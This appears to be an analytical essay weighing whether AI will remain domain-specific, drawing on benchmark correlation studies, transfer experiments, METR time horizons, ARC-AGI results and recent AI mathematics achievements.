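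LeCun and Hassabis disagree about little except vocabulary once a definition of general intelligence specifies a range of tasks. Both accept that people can learn a great many things and that no finite system can learn everything. The usual definitions of AGI specify a range, such as the abilities of a well-educated adult or most paid work, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out building a system that meets them. Hassabis still told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

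### How much structure the world has

A skeptic could still argue that real-world domains differ so much that each needs a learner with its own inductive bias. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support of this claim, but whether it is true depends on how much these domains actually differ, which the theorem doesn't address.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, think that real data from very different domains have something important in common, which is that short programs can describe them. They also think neural networks prefer simple patterns whatever the subject, so that one bias fits many domains. They tested this in several ways:

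- They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into "images", and trained networks designed for photos on them. The tables had no spatial structure at all, but the networks still learned them well enough for the researchers to prove that they would do better than chance on new cases.
- They gave GPT-3 number sequences whose complexity they could measure, and found that it favored the simpler ones. Larger versions of the model did so more strongly.
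- They found the same preference in language models that had random numbers and no training whatsoever.

The result from the untrained models is the most interesting, because their preference must come from the network's design, not from text.

Simplicity in this sense is not enough for learning. A cryptographic hash function is a short program, so its output would be simple by Goldblum and colleagues' measure, but no known learner could predict it. The world has to be simple in a way that a learner can discover in a reasonable time. Goldblum and colleagues also used datasets that people had collected in the hope of finding a pattern, so the datasets are fairly representative of what people want to predict, though not of everything that exists.

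Domains that do need different biases can still share a system. A learner could carry both the plank rule and a soup rule, try each on some examples it had held back, and keep the one that worked. The worry is that with enough rules to choose from, one will look good by luck. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this costs surprisingly little. By a standard result in learning theory, if a learner picks the best of $N$ candidates using $n$ held-back examples, then with 95% confidence the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

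$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a thousand candidates, that is 2.2 percentage points, and with a million candidates it is 2.9. Like most such guarantees, this one holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the held-back examples. Under that condition, a system can include many specialized methods and lose little accuracy from having to choose among them.

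### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI research that is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They think every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. Definitions that cover every computable task aren't feasible. Those based on human abilities aren't consistent, because they call those abilities general when they are not. And if a definition requires a system to perform well on a long list of tasks, assessing the system means testing it on a list that never stops growing.

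They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) instead. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but they reject his use of people as the standard.

The paper tells researchers to give up on generality, but the goal it proposes is itself very general. A single system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would satisfy almost everyone's definition of AGI once it had done the learning. SAI also has trouble with the third test. Speed of learning is easy to measure on one task, but an overall score requires somebody to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human range to those with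 "utility", but they don't define the term.

Their proposal does change what developers would try to build. They favor self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word in a text. But they want systems to predict abstract descriptions of a situation rather than every word or pixel, and to build a "world model" that predicts the results of possible actions. They expect a variety of designs to work better than today's concentration on language models, whose errors they say grow exponentially with the length of the output.

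LeCun supported this last claim in a 2024 lecture by arguing that if a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each word, the chance that $n$ words are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 1%, an answer of 100 words is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 words about once in 23,000 tries. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Neither is true of current models, which often correct their earlier mistakes. They now write long programs that run and long proofs that computers can check, which would be practically impossible if the formula described them.

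### Specialists against generalists

Specialized AI systems could still beat general ones in practice, in which case AI would stay domain-specific because nobody would want a general system. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this, and they argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry. They note that a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one place, and that companies that fall behind at what they do go out of business. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for space in the network, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, owed its success to a design and training specific to that problem.

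Some skeptics also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. But this argument assumes that every task must be learned separately, and the number of useful tasks is finite in practice.

The argument leaves out how much of the training for different jobs overlaps. Suppose there are ten jobs, and learning each one takes 10 units of training. If 8 of those units go on things that all ten jobs require, such as language and basic facts about the world, then ten specialists need 100 units in total, while one generalist needs 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. If the jobs share only 1 unit, the generalist needs 1 + 10 × 9 = 91, and a little negative transfer could wipe out its advantage. Somebody who needs only one of the jobs done should always prefer a specialist, which needs 10. So specialization makes sense where domains have little in common,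 or where one domain matters so much that the others aren't worth training for, and proteins and laundry are a good example of both.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover any task people wanted done, including AI research itself, without anyone building a single agent that could do everything. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

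Drexler's idea answers an obvious complaint that collections of narrow systems work only in domains somebody thought to include. If a service can create the missing specialist on demand, the collection is general even though none of its parts is. Drexler therefore doubted that general ability had to take the form of one mind, but he was not skeptical about what AI would eventually do.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues propose something similar in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They object to how much energy large general models use, but mainly they think such models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding. They would train small language models, each on carefully chosen material from one field and explicit descriptions of how that field's concepts relate. A small general-purpose model would coordinate them. If asked to evaluate a new drug, it would split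 the question into parts, send them to the legal and biochemistry models, and combine the answers. They think a large enough "society" of these specialized models would approach the breadth of AGI and make a single giant model redundant.

This could well save energy, since only the relevant experts would run. It is less clear that it would work as well. The orchestrator has to identify what a problem is about, including problems that fit no expert's field, and detect when the legal expert's answer undermines the biochemistry expert's. Fodor raised the same difficulty about minds made entirely of modules. The more of this judgment the orchestrator has, the more it resembles the general model that the society was meant to replace.

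The record of the past decade mostly favors general systems. Goldblum and colleagues recount how researchers once designed separate methods by hand for images, text and tables, then replaced them with a few kinds of neural network, and then increasingly with one kind, the transformer. General language models have displaced specialized ones for most work with text. In mathematics, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, after people translated the problems into formal languages. A year later, a version of its general model Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English.

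Specialization hasn't disappeared, however. DeepMind gave that version of Gemini extra training in mathematics. LeCun points out that the models that work well for proteins are still specialized, though he mentions the hope that more generic ones will follow. Many large language models also send each word through only some of their parts, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialization inside a single system. That describes the engineering fairly, but if it counts as evidence that specialization wins, then the claim is no longer about how many domains one system can cover.

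A general model also doesn't have to beat specialized programs to use them. It can call a chess program or AlphaFold when it needs one, as a doctor sends blood to a laboratory, and it can write a small specialized program when none exists.

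## Whether AI ability rises together across domains

A model that can call a chess program covers more domains than it could alone, but this is little evidence of whether its own abilities depend on one another. Researchers can test the prediction that AI will stay domain-specific by checking whether making a model better at mathematics also makes it better at law.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing the scores of many models on many tests. A few experiments are more direct, because they train a model on one subject and test it on another.

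### A small example

Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Math | Law | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The models that do better at math also do better at law. The correlation $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores $x$ and $y$ go together, on a scale from −1 to 1:

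$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The math scores differ from their average by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the law scores differ from theirs by −20, −10, 10 and 20. So $r$ is 1,400 ÷ √(2,000 × 1,000), or 0.99. The picture puzzle scores have a correlation of exactly 0 with the scores on both other tests, so a model's math score doesn't help predict its puzzle score.

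A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers often look for one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. In the example, one number per model can replace both the math and the law score but carries no information about the puzzles, so it captures about two-thirds of the variation. It would capture all of the variation if the three tests were perfectly correlated, and one-third if none were correlated. Someone who thinks AI skills are separate should expect a figure close to one-third.

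In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

Correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every law score were 25 points lower, $r$ would still be 0.99. So two abilities can rise together while one stays far below the other.

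### One factor across many tests

The general factor in language models is, if anything, stronger than in people. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that it accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. None of the ten stood apart like the picture puzzles in the example. Each correlated above 0.76 with the factor, so the factor accounts for at least 58% (0.76²) of the variation on each.

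The research group Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how the same models ranked on each. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The second figure would be close to zero if skills in different categories, such as math and coding, were unrelated.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used this regularity to test models with fewer questions. They collected the answers of 65 models to more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. Their method used a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. But it relied on other models' results to estimate how hard those 112 tasks were. So the result shows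 that models rank in much the same order on most tasks, but it doesn't show that a good model will do well on a kind of task no model has tried.

Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### Why scores might rise together anyway

A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a study that includes both will find high correlations between scores on different tests even if developers improved each skill separately. Similarly, in a group of children aged four to fourteen, the taller ones tend to know more words because older children are both taller and better read. Epoch AI warns about this effect of release dates in its own data.

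Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He fitted a straight line to 19 models' scores over time on each of five benchmarks, then analyzed how far each model was above or below the line. The general factor's share dropped from 90% to 77%, so time explains part of the factor but not most of it. Models that scored above the trend in math also tended to score above it in general knowledge and coding.

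Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. This is a good reason not to call the factor "intelligence", but it does little to support the skeptics' case. Size is not specific to any domain, so if enlarging a network makes it better at law, math and coding together, at least one ingredient of progress is general.

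The hardest confound to remove is that developers train for every popular test at once. A company with more money can buy more math problems, code and legal documents, and its model will then be ahead in all three subjects. Test scores would therefore be highly correlated across subjects even if practice in one never helped with another, and adjusting for release date would not correct for this.

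### Whether the factor is breaking up

Krakauer also grouped the models by period and repeated the analysis within each group, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition math and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
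| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the factor was strongest when every company was improving its models the same way, with bigger networks and more data, and that it weakened as companies began to specialize and to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, AI has been getting less general in Spearman's sense while improving at everything.

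The last figure can't support this, because with only four models the analysis finds a dominant factor even in random numbers. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first factor of about 60% on average, close to the observed 64%. Krakauer himself says that the data for this period are too few for a statistical test. The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported, since his tests confirm a general factor in both periods, but seven or eight models are still too few to measure the size of a change with confidence.

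Correlations between benchmark scores could also decline because leading models were approaching full marks on some of these benchmarks. When every model scores between 90% and 95%, the remaining differences are partly due to luck and flawed questions, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative. He reads this as further evidence of specialization, with models gaining in one skill at the expense of another. But subtracting a shared factor produces negative correlations by itself. If a teacher subtracts each student's average from their marks, a student who is above their own average in history has to be below it in something else. With five tests that contribute about equally, this arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and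 Krakauer's was −0.24. The pattern among the remaining correlations does suggest some narrower abilities under the general one, because competition math correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

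If a company stopped collecting legal documents but kept improving its model in other ways, the model would keep getting better at law in a deep world but not in a contingent one. On tasks that nobody has trained for, the strongest models should still be the best in a deep world, but their lead should disappear in a contingent one.

Epoch AI's own evidence slightly favors the contingent world. Its first component captured about half the variation in scores, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced math. The five that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced math as a side effect. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence. It gives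 more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be odd if one kind of practice improved everything.

One way to tell the worlds apart would be to give models a test that their developers had not prepared them for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use to examine patients. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, as expected in a deep world. But one of the tests, in which the model completes patterns of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks when the models saw the puzzles as images. This low correlation is weak evidence, because with only ten models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

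In the same experiments, GPT-5's performance also varied within a single task, a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens. It scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, even though the text contained no new information. People did about equally well with or without the text.

A contingent world, in which developers have to pay for improvement in each domain separately, would not support the claim that AI will stay narrow. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything people want, and expects abilities to keep improving broadly for as long as developers can afford it. AI in such a world would be broad, but weakest in the domains nobody had thought to pay for.

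### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments can avoid the confounds because researchers decide what the model practices. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Reinforcement learning works best in subjects like math and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and skeptics would expect the gains to stay within those subjects.

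In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at math had improved little in other domains. They then used two methods to train one model, Qwen3-14B, on only math problems. With reinforcement learning, the improvement carried over to other domains. When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions, it often got worse at tasks unrelated to math. Whether a skill transfers therefore depends partly on how the model acquires it, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the limited transfer in existing models.

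In another 2025 study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 problems in six fields. Models improved at math, coding and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other fields. But they improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting what a simulated process would do, and questions about tables only when trained on problems from the same field. The researchers pointed out that math, code and science are common in pretraining text, while the other three are rare.

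Chuxuan Hu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same year. They found large gains on tasks similar to the training problems, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish in domains that required a different pattern of reasoning.

Training a model on one task has sometimes improved its performance on a surprisingly different one. In 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a small model to play simple arcade games such as Snake, and it got better at math questions with pictures, even though the training included no equations or diagrams.

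These results are consistent with each other if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. Rulin Shao and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025. They rewarded a Qwen math model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right, and its score on a standard math benchmark still rose by about 21 percentage points. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability beforehand. Random rewards did little for models from other families. If this explanation is right, practice in one domain helps much more in another when the original training text covered both.

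That is close to the skeptics' more modest reply, that language models are broad because their data is broad. But this is a weaker claim than they began with, because training on math alone did improve other abilities. The experiments also used fairly small models from 2025. Companies seldom publish comparable experiments on their largest models, which they now train on a much wider range of tasks.

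Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but its evidence comes mainly from programming and math. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If it didn't, that would be an indirect hint that gains on checkable problems don't transfer freely to other tasks.

### Time horizons

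The evaluation organization METR measures ability in a unit that allows comparison between domains. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR has people attempt the tasks and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

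Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original software tasks, $\beta$ averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it is not how long the model can work by itself.

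METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In science questions, math contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving was doubling far more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

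Skeptics and optimists could both cite these figures. Computer use was behind by a factor of 50, which is less than six doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Driving is a better example for the skeptic. In 20 months, an ability that doubles every four months grows 32-fold while driving only doubles, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold. Their scores over time would still be highly correlated because both are rising, so correlation alone can't settle the argument.

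The comparison is rough because METR had to estimate many of the human times and had only a few domains with short horizons. METR also points out that benchmarks overrepresent tasks that are easy to score, which are the easiest to train on. These benchmarks test hardly any of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

In METR's newest figures, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are still largely about software, and models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

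Kinniment and colleagues also gave the models work that calls for judgment, and found that they improved at it too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A model with a 27-hour horizon in one kind of work may therefore not be competent at a much shorter task of another kind.

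AI ability varies widely even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that coding agents working without help completed 79% of the company's research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

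That last figure implies a 50% horizon of about three hours at most, roughly a ninth of METR's. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a piece of real work AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. Part of the difference arises because METR's testers were new to each task, and someone who already knows a company's code might do in three hours what takes a newcomer days. But METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks it, so benchmarks probably do overstate the length of work AI can handle, though perhaps by less than Naam argues.

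Other critics attack the measurements themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks were contrived and that METR's human sample was very small and biased. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could be the difference between a 12-hour and a 27-hour horizon, but it is much too small to explain a 40-fold difference between domains.

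### Whether the scores can be trusted

All these comparisons assume that a test score reflects an ability. It may not if the model trained on the test's questions, a problem called contamination. Contamination also distorts the general factor. If answers to every popular benchmark are spreading across the internet, later models will absorb more of them and score higher on all the benchmarks together, which would look like growing general ability. Kearns lists other problems, including companies that submit many versions of a model to a public leaderboard and report only the best, and scores that shift when someone rephrases a question or changes the names in an arithmetic problem.

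Flawed questions make a model's score too low, the opposite of the error that remembered answers cause. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in about 82 of its 500 problems. If nobody could pass those 82 without already knowing the answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and any higher score would suggest that the model remembered answers. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the flaws or the remembered answers had the larger effect.

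New tests with secret questions reduce contamination, and work nobody had done before, such as a proof of an open conjecture, avoids it altogether. A deeper disagreement remains about what success on a test means, and it appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2026. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They pointed to the range of what language models can do, from ordinary conversation to olympiad mathematics. They also said that we should not demand more of machines than of people, because no person is an expert at everything and we judge other people intelligent from what they do, without inspecting their brains.

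Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied with Marcus's objection about statistical approximation. No score can refute this as a description of what goes on inside the models, but a claim about ability needs a prediction. The natural one is that a system that only approximates will fail where a person with the same scores would not.

There is some evidence that the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether the versions of their tests that were hard for people were also hard for models. Two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people about as closely as people match each other. The other eight showed no match or tended to do relatively better where people struggled. All ten are from 2025 or early 2026, and the two exceptions were among the strongest, so the mismatch may be shrinking.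 But where it remains, we can infer less from a model's high score than from a person's. An employer can assume that someone who passed the bar exam can read a diagram of a car accident, but would have to check whether a language model that passed can do the same.

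## New problems, learning on the job and the physical world

Many skeptics say that a model might pass the bar exam and still misread a diagram because the exam resembles its training data and the diagram doesn't. They accept that AGI is possible, but they expect current methods to fail on unfamiliar problems, in jobs that take months of experience to learn, and in work that involves handling real objects. AI improved in all three areas in 2026, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

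### Marcus and the odd numbers

In 1998 Gary Marcus described a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers. It was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. A person who sees 0110 become 0110 and 1010 become 1010 will guess that 0111 becomes 0111, but the network answered 0110. The last digit had always been 0 in training, and nothing the network had learned about the other digits carried over to that one.

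Marcus concluded that such networks learn links between the particular values they have seen, rather than a rule that holds for any value, such as "the output equals the input". That is true of this network, but one that applies the same connections to every digit can learn to copy odd numbers from examples with even ones quite easily. The failure therefore came from an unsuitable inductive bias, not from neural networks in general.

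In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus argued that deep learning works well when developers have enormous amounts of data and the test cases resemble that data, and badly otherwise. He wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

His case had changed little by October 2025, when he lectured at the Royal Society in London. According to R&D World, he said that systems "can often have problems" outside the kinds of things they trained on, and mentioned models that drew five hands when asked for three. He also said that scaling, or adding more data and computing power, was only an observed trend and had begun to fade. His favorite AI is AlphaFold 3 because it is so specialized, and he suggested that AGI might not be the right goal for now.

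Marcus's wording, "can often have problems," makes a much safer claim than the one people usually take from him. People also have problems in unfamiliar conditions, such as driving on ice for the first time. The problems would put a limit on AI only if they made the system useless and better training couldn't fix them. Marcus also gives no measure of how far from the training data is too far, and Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unseen sequences has the same weakness.

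He may well have been right that bigger networks and more text would not be enough. The recent jump in ability came with reasoning models, which add a lot of reinforcement learning. The best systems now also write and run programs, which is arguably the kind of hybrid he asked for. So the weakness of pure scaling gives us little reason to expect AI progress to stall.

### Testing how quickly a system learns

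Chollet's work offers a way to test for novelty. His 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills comes with a long formula, which in simplified form is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure of intelligence. The score also rises with the difficulty of generalizing, because repeating what the examples already show takes little intelligence. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

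He therefore published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, meant to hold the bottom of the fraction roughly constant. The puzzles need only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and each has its own rule and just a few examples. In one puzzle, each example shows a black grid with green lines beside a copy in which some black squares have turned yellow. Most people soon notice that the yellow squares are the ones that green lines completely enclose. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to color every square correctly.

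Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, while ordinary people averaged 64% on one set of the puzzles in a study by Solim LeGris and colleagues. That December, one of OpenAI's first strong reasoning models scored 87.5% using a huge amount of computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. People averaged about 60% on it, and the best models at first scored below 5%. By December, the best score was 54.2%, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

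In early 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games in which the player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports that people solved the games reliably at launch, while every leading model scored under 1%. These are some of the scores since then, from ARC Prize's *Results*:

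| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small's results are the most useful in the table for a skeptic. The model is nearly as good as GPT-6 at the first set of puzzles but very bad at the games, so being good at one kind of unfamiliar problem doesn't make a model good at another. But the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on the games within about eight months of the launch.

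Some of the improvement came from a change in the test setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI objected in the summer because the official test discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, wanted identical conditions for every company. OpenAI's objection was reasonable, since people tested on a game keep their memory between moves. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

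The result most relevant to Chollet's definition concerns how much experience GPT-6 Astra needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI could finish the games.

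People are still cheaper than AI at these games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. In July a purpose-built agent called Tycho solved all 25 public games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That is about $119 per game, nearly seven times the roughly $18 a tester received for finishing one.

Tycho is also a good example of a domain-specific system succeeding before a general one. Its builders designed it to write and test a small model of each game's rules. Astra, a general model, then did much the same thing on the hidden games, inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the rules. This looks like a win for general methods, with the large reservation that developers know these benchmarks exist and can train on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 was using the benchmark's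 color codes in its reasoning, though the prompt had never mentioned them. Such practice counts in the denominator of Chollet's fraction, as does everything a model read in training. A model can therefore beat people on actions per game and still be a much less efficient learner by the full formula.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, gave skeptics a more striking example of failure. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

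Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely above a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, even though they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped them.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed a Claude model as co-author and which he later said had started as a joke. The paper had errors of its own but made two good points. First, the test required models to print every move, which for big stacks could exceed their maximum answer length. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles on which the models scored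 zero had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three.

Marcus answered that eight disks take only 255 moves, well within the limit, and models failed there too, so the Hanoi result stands. It shows that the models of early 2025 could not carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake, even with instructions. Most people couldn't do it in their heads either. This was a weakness, and a strange one in a computer, but it wasn't evidence that the puzzle was too unfamiliar, since the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks.

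This weakness has also shrunk a great deal. A single error makes a long proof fail when a computer checks it line by line.

### Mathematics that nobody had done

Open problems in mathematics test AI models on questions whose answers cannot have been in their training data. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged the models to be at about the level of contest problems, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In February, mathematicians set ten research questions chosen because they were unlikely to be in any training set, and AI models solved more than half within a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in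 ideas from a distant area of mathematics.

On October 6, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, all from one model. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing.

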